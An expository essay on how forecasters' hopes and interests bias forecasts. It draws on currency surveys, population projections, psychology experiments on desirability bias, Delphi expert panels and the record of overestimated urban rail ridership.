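# How forecasters' values distort technology scenarios: evidence from transport, cities and energy, and checks for AI forecasts

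## What it means for a forecaster's values to enter a forecast

People who forecast technology usually care how it turns out. Some have a product to sell or a harm they hope to prevent, and others simply find one future more attractive than another. Value contamination is a change in a forecast that comes from what the forecaster wants or fears rather than from evidence about what will happen.

A survey of Japanese companies in the 1980s offers a small example. From May 1985 the Japan Center for International Finance telephoned foreign-exchange experts at 44 firms twice a month and asked where the yen would stand against the dollar in one, three and six months. Exporters profit from a weak yen and importers from a strong one. Ito (1988), in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*, compared two years of answers and found that each group's forecasts leaned towards the rate that would benefit it.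 Over one month the yen rose by 2.1 per cent on average, while exporters had expected about 0.8 per cent and importers 1.9. Self-interest does not fully explain the errors, because over three months the yen rose by 6 per cent on average and none of the 44 firms, importers included, had expected that much.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast states what will probably happen, with or without a numerical probability. A projection states what follows if certain assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. A scenario describes a course of events, which its author may present as likely, possible or desirable. *Anticipating the Future* (2025), a short guide to the vocabulary, explains that planners often use scenarios to challenge assumptions and explore what could happen. A normative scenario starts from a future the author wants and works out how to reach it. For example,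 it might describe a country free of malaria by 2040 and the vaccines and spending needed to get there. Values belong in a normative scenario, but they become a problem when somebody quotes the scenario as a forecast.

Projections often run into the same trouble, as population statistics show. Demographers calculate a future population from assumptions about births, deaths and migration, and an unexpected fall in births doesn't make their arithmetic wrong. But many users never consider the assumptions, according to *Understanding Population Projections* (2014), a guide from the Population Reference Bureau. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traced the distinction between projections and forecasts to an embarrassing error. P.K. Whelpton, who pioneered the method, had called his figures estimates. When the birth rate turned upwards in the mid-1940s,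 the official figures proved badly wrong. Agencies could not simply stop publishing them, so they called them projections to protect themselves from blame. Users carried on as before, reasoning that a census office would not print numbers nobody could use.

Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts*, call the distinction between projections and forecasts false wherever the author has any intent to predict. A demographer could compute any number of projections but publishes only a few, and the only sensible reason to present one as the central projection is that it seems most likely. This argument seems right for central projections, so it is fair to compare them with what happens. It is less convincing for a projection published to show what an unlikely assumption would do.

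Readers' values can also enter through their choice of projection. Keyfitz described users who find the assumptions buried in small print, turn to the final numbers and pick whichever projection gives the result they had in mind. He thought they might as well have picked from a list of random numbers.

### Where a preference can act

A forecast has five parts: a question, inputs, a model structure, judgement, and a selection of what to publish. When framing the question, a forecaster with a cause can choose a measure or target year that favours it. Where the evidence allows a range of inputs, the forecaster's preference can decide which end to use. In its 1982 projections, the US Census Bureau assumed net immigration of 450,000 a year, which implicitly put illegal immigration at zero. This assumption let the bureau avoid accusing the Department of Justice of tolerating lawbreaking. Keyfitz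 presumed that this was the bureau's reason, though that is a guess about motive.

Model structure is the rule that turns inputs into a result, and a forecaster's preference can favour one defensible rule over another. That choice can change the result greatly. The United States at that time had about 3.6 million births and 2 million deaths a year. Without migration, the population would grow by 40 million in a generation if those numbers stayed constant, but shrink by 25 million if the birth and death rates at each age stayed constant instead. Keyfitz looked in the past record for a reason to prefer one assumption over the other and found none. A writer who fears overcrowding and one who fears decline can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data without either making a mistake.

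Judgement covers the adjustments that people make once they see a result. A forecaster who sees an unwelcome figure suspects an error and rechecks the inputs, but lets a welcome figure through. Finally, somebody selects what to publish. Whelpton once printed 27 projections, combining three levels each of fertility, mortality and migration. If an office prints only three of the 27 and labels one "medium", its preferences can influence those choices even if all 27 calculations are sound.

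### Values that belong in forecasting

Many values enter forecasting without biasing it. Even the strict ideal of value-free science, as described in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023), lets moral and political values guide the choice of topic while keeping them out of the assessment of evidence. A researcher who forecasts malaria deaths because malaria is terrible has not yet biased the forecast.

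The consequences of mistakes are a harder case. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make moral judgements as part of assessing evidence. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

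Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child, so a vet and a doctor cannot rely on the same verdict. They can use the same probability, because each can weigh it against what is at stake. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability of p is just accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey denied that scientists accept that hypothesis either, though he ranked the objection among the weightiest against his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

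For forecasting, Jeffrey's division of labour works well enough in practice. Keyfitz credits a version of it to the demographer Muhsam, writing in 1956: the forecaster supplies a probability for each possible population, and the user, who knows what an error in either direction would cost, chooses the figure to plan for. Take a forecaster who puts the probability of a water shortage at 20 per cent. A reservoir that proves needless costs C, and a shortage without a reservoir costs M. If p is the probability of a shortage, building is the better bet when

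p × M > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + M).

If a shortage would cost nine times as much as a needless reservoir, the threshold for building is a 10 per cent chance of a shortage, and the region should build. That ratio already accounts for the fear of a shortage, so a forecaster who raises the reported chance to 60 per cent to make sure the reservoir is built counts that fear twice.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, objects that the consequences of errors matter long before anyone has a probability to report. Researchers choose a level of statistical significance, and for any given test, a level that produces fewer false alarms also produces more missed effects. They also decide whether to count doubtful data. Users never see most of these choices and so cannot weigh them. I think Douglas is right about any forecast built on patchy data, and even an honestly reported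 probability of 20 per cent will partly reflect such decisions.

Douglas nevertheless limits the role of values. In her account, the consequences of an error help to determine how much evidence to require, but value judgements have no direct place in the argument for what is true. Jeffrey drew much the same line when he criticised decision rules under which people assume the worst, or the best, of all possible worlds for themselves. Such rules presuppose that Nature is sensitive to human likes and dislikes, which conflicts with "a basic attitude which we all share, in our lucid moments". So a planner may publish a deliberately high figure because a shortage is worse than a surplus, provided that the figure is labelled as deliberately high, but if it is labelled a forecast, the planner's values have contaminated it.

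### A simple model of forecast error

A short equation helps to separate a wish from everything else that can go wrong:

forecast = outcome + shared error + (strength of bias × desirability) + noise

Shared error is the error common to forecasters of the time. Desirability measures how much the forecaster wants a higher outcome, and it is negative if they want a lower one. Strength of bias is how far each unit of desirability moves the forecast, and it is zero if the forecaster's values have no effect. Noise is any remaining error specific to that forecast. Subtracting the outcome from both sides gives the signed error, which is positive when the forecast was too high and negative when it was too low.

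A single wrong forecast gives one signed error, but three unknown terms could have contributed to it. If an enthusiast forecasts 130 and the outcome is 100, wishful thinking may have added the extra 30, or everyone, including sceptics, may have been 30 too high that year. A correct forecast does not rule out wishful thinking either, since a wish that adds 20 can cancel a shared error of −20.

Comparing two groups with opposite wishes helps separate the effect of those wishes from the error the groups share. Ito modelled each firm's forecast as a common part based on public information, a constant tendency to forecast high or low specific to the firm, and a random disturbance. Subtracting one firm's forecast from another's removes the common part, even if nobody knows what it was. In his one-month figures, the exporters' signed error was 0.8 − 2.1 = −1.3 percentage points and the importers'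 was 1.9 − 2.1 = −0.2. Averaging over 51 surveys removes much of the noise. Scoring desirability as −1 for exporters and +1 for importers gives a shared error of −0.75 and a bias of 0.55. More than half of the exporters' error therefore had nothing to do with their being exporters. The importers were just as biased, but they came close to the truth because their bias happened to offset most of the shared error.

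That split assumes that the two groups wanted opposite outcomes equally strongly. Only the gap of 1.1 points between them doesn't depend on this assumption. The method also can't detect a wish that all the forecasters share, because the wish becomes part of the shared error and subtraction removes it.

### Other reasons why wish and forecast agree

Ignorance is the most ordinary alternative to values as an explanation for forecast errors. Forecasters who all miss the same development will err in the same direction, and some of them will happen to favour that direction. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) attributes a long run of forecasts that were too high to surprises that nobody had modelled. Light (1985), in *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions*, gave three reasons besides politics why forecasts for the American pension system had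 been wrong: the social and economic environment, technique, and "assumption drag", the habit of keeping an assumption after events have made it outdated.

Strategic misrepresentation means knowingly giving a false forecast to win approval, money or support. The forecaster's goal changes the published number but not their private belief. Desirability bias, the tendency to give an outcome a higher probability because one wants it, is a competing explanation for a distorted forecast. The two look alike in published forecasts, so telling them apart requires evidence of what the forecaster privately believed, such as an internal estimate that differs from the published one.

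Selection can make forecasts look too optimistic even when no forecaster is wishful or dishonest. Suppose that ten proposals are each truly worth 100, and that honest but imprecise forecasts put five at 120 and five at 80. The average error is zero, but a funder who backs every proposal forecast above 110 will back five projects, each worth 20 less than forecast. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that forecasts without bias across all proposals look too optimistic among the chosen ones whenever the forecast influences the choice, and that a stricter threshold increases the shortfall. They acknowledge substantial evidence that deliberate deception occurs, but deny that one-sided error among completed projects can prove it. Editors who print the most striking of many honest forecasts would produce the same pattern.

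In reverse causation, the belief produces the preference. An investor concludes on good evidence that a new battery will succeed, buys shares in its maker, and then wants it to succeed. In a survey of such investors, wishes and forecasts would closely agree even though the strength of bias is zero. This objection applies less to Ito's firms, because a company does not become an exporter based on its currency desk's view of next month's yen. A preference can also be legitimate evidence when the person who holds it can bring about the outcome. For example, a company's wish to open a factory is a fair reason to expect one.

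### Four marks of contamination

No single observation excludes all these rivals. Four marks together make a reasonable case.

1. The error runs in the preferred direction. Checking this takes a signed error and a record of the preference from before the outcome was known, since people readily attribute motives to a forecaster who turned out wrong. On its own the mark is weak, because chance alone would produce it about half the time.

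2. The error sits in an input that was open to choice. If all the available estimates of an input agreed, a forecaster who used it revealed nothing about any wish. If they ranged widely and the forecaster took the end that gave the welcome answer, the choice needs an explanation. Ito's survey cannot supply this mark, because it recorded only the firms' final numbers.

3. People with opposite preferences err the other way. The comparison is between the groups, and both may still miss on the same side of the outcome, as the exporters and importers did. This is the best evidence against shared ignorance, though reverse causation can imitate it.

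4. The forecast resists contrary evidence. Honest error should shrink as news comes in. Slow learning is not proof of a wish, however: Ito pointed out that a strong prior belief could keep a rational forecaster wrong for some time, and assumption drag would look similar. Uneven resistance is more telling, where a forecaster revises at once on welcome news and asks for further study when the news is bad.

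## How wanting an outcome changes the probability people give it

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a wish pushes someone towards a particular conclusion. Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence in 1990 and argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it from the information they have. A wish therefore affects a forecast indirectly, by changing how the forecaster handles evidence.

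### How a wish acts on evidence

An engineer who hopes that electric lorries will replace diesel ones by 2040 may first let that hope affect the search for evidence, by asking whether electric lorries could take over, looking for signs that they could, and finding falling battery prices. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007), a review of the experiments, explains that people generally look for evidence that fits the hypothesis they are testing. They do this even when they have no stake in the answer, but what they want can determine which hypothesis they test.

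The wish then affects how hard the engineer questions the evidence they find, as with the forecaster who rechecks only the unwelcome figures. The psychologists Ditto and Lopez produced this behaviour in 1992 with a fake medical test. People who thought the result meant an unfavourable diagnosis took longer to accept that the test had finished, repeated it more often and rated it less accurate than did people who thought the condition was harmless.

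Finally, wanting an outcome influences how people interpret ambiguous evidence. In a 1987 experiment, Kunda told participants that half of American marriages end in divorce and described a person with six attributes, such as being independent. Other participants read about a person with the six opposite attributes. Both groups decided that whichever attributes they shared with the person protected against divorce, and on average they put their own chance of divorcing at 20 per cent. That estimate could be partly right if the participants came from a group that divorces less than average. Their explanations are harder to defend, because independence and its opposite can't each protect better than the other.

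In *Wishful Thinking*, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied people whose wishes conflicted with their beliefs. They recruited 36 people who expected to have children and believed that home care was better for a child than day care. Half of them planned to use day care anyway, so they had a reason to hope they were wrong. Everyone read two invented studies with opposite results. One had randomly assigned children to home care or day care, and the other had compared statistically matched groups. The researchers swapped the results for half the participants, and those who planned to use day care had a higher opinion of the matched study when it favoured day care. On a nine-point scale where 9 meant that home care was far superior, their average belief fell from 7.72 to 4.89. Among people who planned to use home care, it fell only from 7.89 to 7.17.

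Because the evidence was evenly balanced, moving to the middle of the scale was arguably more reasonable, and those who planned on home care may have changed their minds too little. Still, people with almost the same initial belief read the same evidence and ended more than two points apart, each group leaning towards the answer that suited its plans. Each group had only 18 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017) reports a larger experiment, with 811 people and an analysis fixed in advance. Participants revised their beliefs about who would win an election more when the new evidence favoured the candidate they wanted. The effect was modest, with the desirability of the evidence accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

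### Picking an outcome and stating its probability

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Surveys like this cannot rule out that people came to support the candidate they expected to win, or that the two camps had heard different news. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which the researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and the participants had no control over it, and they found just 17 reports.

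Most of the experiments used games of chance. Typically, the experimenter tells participants what share of a pack of cards is marked, says they will win or lose money if they draw a marked card, and asks whether they expect to draw one. Across 12 samples of 841 people in total, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they did not. At that ratio, someone who predicts a marked card 40 per cent of the time when it would lose them money would predict one about 60 per cent of the time when it would win them money. But when experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead, the average effect was a hundredth of a standard deviation, or practically nothing.

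Someone who knows that half the cards are marked can give a marked card a 50 per cent chance and still predict "marked" because they want that outcome. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) call this biased guessing, and they ran five experiments that supported the explanation in *The desirability bias in predictions*. If they are right, a forecaster's wishes can affect a yes-or-no answer to "Will this happen by 2040?" more than they affect a probability estimate.

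Outside card games, though, forecasters usually aren't given the right probability. Krizan and Windschitl found a few experiments on less mechanical outcomes, such as dart contests and share prices. Across five samples with 409 people, desirability raised the stated probability by 0.20 standard deviations. If people's estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that would be 4 points. The results varied a good deal. In two experiments, people put their own darts team's chance of winning 3 to 10 points higher than the opposing team did, even though the experimenter had only just created the teams. Promising people a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones share index moved in a certain way had no detectable effect on the probability they gave that movement.

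*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017) gives more reason to doubt that wanting an outcome changes the probability people give it. Participants received all the information relevant to an estimate, so that differences in knowledge could not be mistaken for the effect of hope, and the study found no evidence of a genuinely motivational bias. The design isolates the effect of a wish on the final estimate, but it can reveal much less about the search for evidence, because the experimenters supplied the evidence. Technology forecasters choose their own evidence, so they have an opportunity for bias that these participants lacked.

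### Football fans who were paid to be right

A small laboratory prize may be too weak to make anyone care about the outcome. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, instead studied fans of American football. Each week of the 17-week 2008 season, the fans predicted the winner and winning margin of the coming games. They could earn up to $3.50 a week but lost 25 cents for each point of average error in their margins, so an average error of 14 points left them with nothing for the week.

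The 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the surveys were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team to win if it was their favourite. The gap was still 16 points after the researchers controlled for the bookmakers' expected margin, the actual result, the team's quality and the fan's familiarity with it. The gap also grew in weeks when fans said they particularly wanted a win, which is hard to explain by their knowledge of the team.

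After four months of results, the fans still expected their team to win too many games overall, and this bias was as strong at the end of the season as after four weeks. They got better at picking which games their team would win, but their predicted margins showed no such improvement.

The bias was largest in close games. When the bookmakers' figures implied an even chance, fans picked their favourite team about 70 per cent of the time. Some may have thought the game was even and picked their team out of loyalty, so this does not mean they would have put its chance at 70 per cent. But such loyal picks are unlikely to explain the whole bias, because fans also predicted margins that were too favourable to their teams.

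Many fans who predict that their team will win seem to believe it. In *Is optimism real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) tested this by offering people either $5 or $50 for correctly picking the winner of a single game. Even with $50 at stake, fans of a team were much more likely to pick it than people who supported neither side. Answers to follow-up questions also strongly suggested that many of the optimists believed their predictions.

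Love, Kopeć and Guest later tested for optimism using the fact that every win in the league is another team's loss. If each team's fans forecast more wins for it than other people do, the forecasts cannot all come true, and the excess is detectable before the season starts. The three researchers found such optimism about the 2015 season among fans and among reporters who covered a single team for the sports network ESPN. The reporters' optimism may not come from wanting their team to win, because someone who follows one team closely hears more about its improvements than about its rivals'.

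### Expert panels

In a Delphi survey, a panel of experts answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The American research organisation RAND developed the method in the 1950s, and planners often use it for questions with little hard data. Some surveys ask the experts how desirable each development would be as well as how probable it is. *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2020) describes one such survey on air travel in 2035, which also asked about the likely impact on the industry.

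Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, compared experts' ratings of desirability and probability in six Delphi studies. Experts systematically gave desirable developments higher probabilities than neutral ones, and undesirable developments lower probabilities. The gap narrowed over successive rounds but did not always disappear. Ecken and colleagues worried most about panels whose members all strongly want the same thing, because discussion among them does little to correct the bias.

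They proposed adjusting the probabilities after the survey, using the experts' own desirability ratings. A simplified version of the idea is:

adjusted probability = stated probability − b × (desirability rating − neutral rating)

Here b is how many percentage points the stated probability tends to rise with each step of desirability. Suppose b is 4 and the scale runs from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. If an expert rates a development 5 and gives it a 70 per cent chance, the adjusted probability is 70 − 4 × 2 = 62 per cent.

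Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, applied Ecken's full procedure to a survey of 110 experts on how covid would affect European football. They found it laborious and recommended simpler methods, such as correlating the experts' desirability ratings with their probability estimates, or statistically removing the part of the estimates that desirability predicts.

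Both the full procedure and the simpler ones have the weakness that experts in a Delphi survey only report what they want, whereas an experimenter can assign the prize at random. By Krizan and Windschitl's standard, the panels show only that preference and expectation go together. When the futurist Andy Hines described Ecken's work on his blog, Andy Hinesight, someone, evidently Ecken, pointed out in reply that the events were not under the experts' personal control, so the experts could not have been expecting to bring about what they wanted. But governments and companies spend money on outcomes that people want, so an expert may still have good reason to think a desirable vaccine more likely than an undesirable disease. Subtracting the whole association would then remove knowledge along with bias. The adjusted figure is more useful as a second result printed beside the first, and Ecken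 and colleagues offered it as a complement to the usual results.

Often nobody can make the adjustment, because the survey didn't ask about desirability. *A look into the future of blockchain technology* (2021) left that question out to keep its survey short and stop people dropping out. The choice of panel can also distort the forecast. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (2025) lists panellists' value systems and their personal or institutional interests among the influences on their answers. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* (2026) adds that organisers rarely choose panellists at random, and that people with similar training and backgrounds can produce an artificial consensus. An outsider might easily mistake this for independent agreement.

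### When people expect what they dread

Some people expect the worst because they fear it. The best evidence for this is on bracing for loss, in which people lower their hopes to soften a possible disappointment. Krizan and Windschitl describe experiments by Shepperd and colleagues in which students who were short of money thought they were more likely to receive an extra university bill than better-off students thought they were. In another experiment, students were more pessimistic about testing positive for an invented enzyme deficiency if they had heard it was severe. This pessimism appeared only when the bad news would affect the forecaster, and it seemed to grow as the news approached.

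Wanting an outcome can also draw attention to the obstacles to it. Krizan and Windschitl put people into teams for a trivia contest and paid them more if their teammate won. They were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. They seem to have concentrated on what their teammate knew and forgotten that the opponent would find baroque music hard as well. A forecaster who badly wants a technology to succeed might dwell on its problems and neglect those of its competitors.

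There is much less evidence about forecasters who feel a duty to warn. The experiments on bracing concern people awaiting their own bad news, usually soon, whereas a public warning may concern a disaster that would strike everyone in thirty years. A high published probability may also be strategic misrepresentation, meant to help prevent the disaster. The limited evidence from expert panels suggests the opposite bias, since Ecken's experts gave undesirable developments lower probabilities on average. There could still be a minority who inflate the dangers, and people who warn for a living may differ from people who agree to join a panel. It is reasonable to suspect that pessimism distorts technology forecasts, but little direct evidence supports this.

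### What weakens the bias

Paying people for accuracy has a poor record as a remedy for this bias. In the card games, the odds of predicting a wanted outcome were 2.09 times those of predicting an unwanted one when experimenters stressed accuracy or paid for it, and 2.31 times when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, though there were too few experiments to rule out a real one. Football fans remained optimistic even with $50 at stake. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* (Colombo, Bucher and Inbar, 2015) found that people's judgements of a scientific hypothesis depended partly on whether it offended them morally, even after allowing for how credible they had thought it beforehand, and that payment did not remove this bias. There are exceptions, such as an early experiment with flashing lights in which desirability significantly raised the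 probabilities stated by unpaid participants but not by those who could earn money for accuracy.

Feedback has also reduced bias only in some cases. The football fans got prompt, clear results every week and stayed biased. The Delphi panels became less biased between rounds, but their feedback was what other experts thought, since nobody yet knew what would happen. Hearing from people with other preferences may therefore help more than being proved wrong, although some of the change could be experts moving towards the group average.

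Precise questions look like a more promising way to limit the bias. Wanting an outcome had little effect on the probability people gave it when they knew the odds, and among the football fans it mattered least when one team was clearly stronger. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain themselves when they expect someone to check their answer against the outcome, and this is only possible if the question is clear enough to check. Beiderbeck and colleagues tried to limit the bias in advance by showing their experts two arguments for and two against each development.

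Long-range technology forecasts usually have none of these protections. Few forecasters earn anything extra for being right about traffic or electricity demand in thirty years, and many will have retired before the result is known. Even then, a phrase such as "widespread adoption" may leave them room to argue about whether they were right. The long horizon may itself make forecasters more optimistic. Gilovich and colleagues found that people became less overoptimistic about their own performance on a task as it drew near, apparently because they felt more accountable and thought harder about what could go wrong.

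## Choosing inputs that give the wanted answer: rail passenger forecasts

Urban rail has a long record of forecasts made under these conditions. A city that wants a new line usually has to forecast passenger numbers before it can get funding, and those forecasts can be checked against actual numbers once the trains run. The forecasts come from computer models, but the planners who supply the models' assumptions about jobs, cars, fares and much else often want the line to be built.

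### The four-step travel model

Planners traditionally forecast a line's passengers by dividing the region into zones and estimating travel between them in four steps. They have some choice over the inputs to each step.

1. *How many trips?* Planners estimate how many trips begin and end in each zone from its population, jobs, household income and car ownership. If they assume more downtown jobs, the model produces more commuters.

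2. *Where to?* The model pairs origins with destinations, a step known as trip distribution. Rail suits journeys into a dense centre, so a planner who assumes that more trips end there gives the line more potential passengers.

3. *By which means?* The model divides the trips among cars, buses, trains and walking by comparing their time and cost. Low fares, frequent trains, good connecting buses and expensive parking all favour rail.

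4. *By which route?* The model assigns the trips to particular roads and lines, which gives the number of passengers on the new one.

Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* explains that each step feeds the next, so small differences in the assumptions can grow. Suppose people in a corridor make 200,000 trips a day, 20 per cent of those trips go downtown, and 25 per cent of the downtown trips are by train. The line then carries 10,000 passengers a day. If a planner raises each figure by a fifth, to 240,000 trips, 24 per cent and 30 per cent, the forecast rises by 73 per cent to 17,280.

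Each of those changes can look reasonable. *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game* (Lave, 1991) describes planners who have a range of plausible values for each of several inputs and always choose the end of the range that favours the rail line. One experienced forecaster called the result "compound optimism". Outsiders can rarely detect it because few people can interpret the model's output. Sometimes even the forecaster can't interpret it, because someone else built the model.

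### How many passengers appeared

From the 1960s the US government paid a large share of the cost of new urban rail lines. In *A Desire Named Streetcar*, Pickrell (1992) checked the forecasts that local officials had for eight of these projects when they chose rail over cheaper options, and tried to compare them with passenger counts from the same stage of each line's operation.

Only Washington's system carried more than half of its forecast passengers, and it still fell 28 per cent short. Even that result was partly luck, because construction ran nine years late and downtown employment grew by nearly 25 per cent during the delay. Baltimore and Portland attracted somewhat less than half the forecast number, and the remaining lines less than a third. Construction costs exceeded the forecast by 17 per cent in Sacramento and by more than 150 per cent in Washington, with most of the other cities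 in between. Delays added years of inflation to the costs, but most of the projects also had large overruns in real terms.

Whether a rail line looks successful can depend on which forecast its ridership is compared with. Portland's planners originally forecast 42,400 daily passengers for 1990, but shortly before the line opened they predicted 17,000 for its first year. Ridership beat the later forecast by 3,000, and Lave reports that the local media called the line a success.

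Pickrell also compared the forecast inputs with what happened. Each cell in this selection from the results gives the forecast followed by the actual figure.

| City | Downtown jobs (thousands) | Minutes between trains at peak times | Daily downtown parking (1988 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 361 / 426 | 2–4 / 3–6 | 2.40 / 5.50 |
| Atlanta | 184 / 170 | 1.5 / 6 | 2.60 / 2.25 |
| Baltimore | no forecast | 4 / 6 | no forecast |
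| Miami | 74 / 82 | 6 / 6 | 2.50 / 2.25 |
| Buffalo | 71 / 51 | 2.8 / 6 | 3.35 / 3.00 |
| Pittsburgh | 145 / 147 | 1–1.7 / 3 | no forecast |
| Portland | 83 / 84 | 5–10 / 7–15 | 2.90 / 4.00 |
| Sacramento | 116 / 127 | 7.5 / 15 | 4.25 / 5.00 |

Lave named inflated job figures as one of the easiest ways to raise a forecast, and criticised Pickrell for not questioning whether the economic assumptions were realistic. But the job forecasts were too low in five of the seven cities that made them, although in Washington the long delay explains some of the error. Errors in the parking forecasts favoured rail in three cities and counted against it in three. Of the inputs in the table, train frequency best fits the suspicion that forecasters chose values to favour rail, since every city except Miami assumed more frequent trains than it later ran.

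Pickrell calculated that the errors in all the measured inputs together explain less than half of the shortfall in passengers everywhere except Buffalo, where they could explain all of it. The rest must have come from the structure of the models, the way planners used them, or a misreading or possibly misrepresentation of the results. Optimistic choices may still have caused some of it, because a model also needs values for things like how readily passengers will change from a bus to a train, and these are harder to check afterwards than a count of jobs. But Pickrell's figures don't support the simple explanation that planners got high passenger forecasts by assuming too many jobs in the city centre.

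### Rail compared with roads

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, assembled a larger sample of 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. The forecasts overestimated rail passengers by an average of 106 per cent. For every 100 people who used the trains, in other words, planners had forecast 206, so the share of forecast passengers who appeared was

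100 / 206 = 0.49, or about 49 per cent.

This average excludes two German projects that the researchers treated as statistical outliers. The article's figures imply that these two attracted roughly twice as many passengers as forecast. Including them lowers the average overestimate to 65 per cent and raises actual ridership to about 60 per cent of the forecast. The article reports both results, but its summary gives only the larger overestimate. Its evidence also overlaps with Pickrell's, because the sample draws on his earlier federal report.

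Road forecasts were often wrong too, and half of them missed by more than 20 per cent. But some were too high and others too low, and traffic was on average 9.5 per cent higher than forecast. Hoque (2022), in *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts*, later compiled data on 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe and found traffic 6 per cent below forecast on average. These figures concern individual roads rather than national traffic, and they show far less bias than the rail forecasts.

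Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that ordinary uncertainty can explain the road errors, but that the rail errors are so large and consistent that they must be intentional. Their road data give a reason for caution about inferring intent from large errors. After 1980, Danish planners badly underestimated traffic on new roads, and the average error grew from 3 to 55 per cent in about a decade. The researchers attribute this to assumption drag and do not accuse anyone of lying. The planners had fitted their models to the oil crises of the 1970s and treated a temporary fall in driving as permanent.

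The comparison with roads suggests that wanting a project is not enough to inflate its forecast. Highway departments presumably want their roads as much as transit agencies want their railways, so road forecasts would otherwise be too high as well. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that rail forecasts differ because rail projects usually compete harder for funding. They also speculate that forecasts will favour rail where politicians badly want people to leave their cars, because politicians may use a forecast to show that they are doing something about congestion.

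Flyvbjerg and colleagues' most direct claim about values concerns trip distribution, the second step of the model. They write that planners often adapt this step to fit national or city policies for increasing rail traffic, when ideally they would base it on data about where people travel. When planners do this, the forecast shows the policy succeeding because they assumed it would.

The evidence for this claim is weaker than the passenger counts. Uncertainty about trip distribution and deliberately slanted forecasts were the two most common causes given for errors in rail forecasts. The researchers asked managers about 16 road and rail projects but relied on earlier studies for the other 218, and they could not always separate what managers had said from what other researchers had concluded. The label "deliberately slanted" may therefore mix managers' admissions with other researchers' accusations.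 The article also gives no count of the models that planners had adapted to policy. The practice is plausible, but its contribution to the 106 per cent is unknown.

### Lies, pressure and sincere belief

Local officials had a financial reason to welcome generous forecasts. Pickrell gives the example of a city choosing among several projects. The city's transit system would cost $51 million a year with a new busway and $91 million with a heavy-rail line in a tunnel, counting construction and operation. After federal grants, the city would pay $40 million with the busway and $46 million with the tunnel. For another $6 million a year of its own money, it could have a system that cost $40 million more, as long as its forecasts were good enough to win the grant.

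Consultants, in turn, depend on such officials for work. Martin Wachs, a planning professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, interviewed consultants about this, and Lave quotes from the results. The consultants admitted that to succeed in the business, they had to adjust forecasts to the client's wishes. One defended himself by saying he was less dishonest than some of his rivals. Wachs also knew of at least five people who had been fired and blacklisted for objecting when told to "revise" a forecast or for telling newspapers about distorted ones.

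This is the best evidence of strategic misrepresentation in rail forecasting, because it comes from people who knew that the published figure differed from their own estimate. However, it cannot show how common the practice was. John Kain, a Harvard economist, described in detail how forecasters exaggerated and misrepresented the figures in Dallas. He also asserted that similar abuses occurred in virtually every metropolitan area, but one city is a small basis for that conclusion.

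Wachs observed that the most effective planner is sometimes one who can "cloak advocacy in the guise of scientific or technical rationality", and he objected to this on ethical grounds. The American planners' code of ethics put the public interest first and required full, clear and accurate information for citizens and officials. A planner can argue openly for a railway without breaking that requirement, but presenting the argument as the output of a neutral model does break it, because voters then don't know to discount it as opinion.

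Other planners seem to have believed their forecasts. Lave describes idealists who turned down well-paid consulting work because they wanted better cities. They were so sure how people ought to commute that they convinced themselves people would commute that way. When a forecast disappoints such a planner, he decides that the assumed growth in household income was too high, cuts it by 20 per cent and finds the new result much more reasonable. Kain wrote of an "unswerving and blind commitment", which also suggests sincere belief more than deception.

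Checking only unwelcome results can produce the same bias, with forecasters even less aware of it. A forecaster told Transfers Magazine that every new run of a model seemed to uncover some earlier omission or error, but under time pressure people might not look for them unless ridership came out low. Suppose half the forecasts contain a mistake that adds 20 per cent and the other half a mistake that subtracts 20 per cent. If planners correct every mistake that lowers a forecast but none that raises one, the average forecast will be 10 per cent too high, even though each correction was honest.

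*The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters* reports interviews with 29 modellers in the United States and Canada, and finds that corruption is a poor explanation for most of the bias. The modellers most likely to introduce bias, or to let others misuse their work, assumed that their work had little influence on policy. Some were disillusioned and others were content not to ask questions, but both groups made excuses and avoided looking closely at what happened to their forecasts. The resulting bias seemed unintended.

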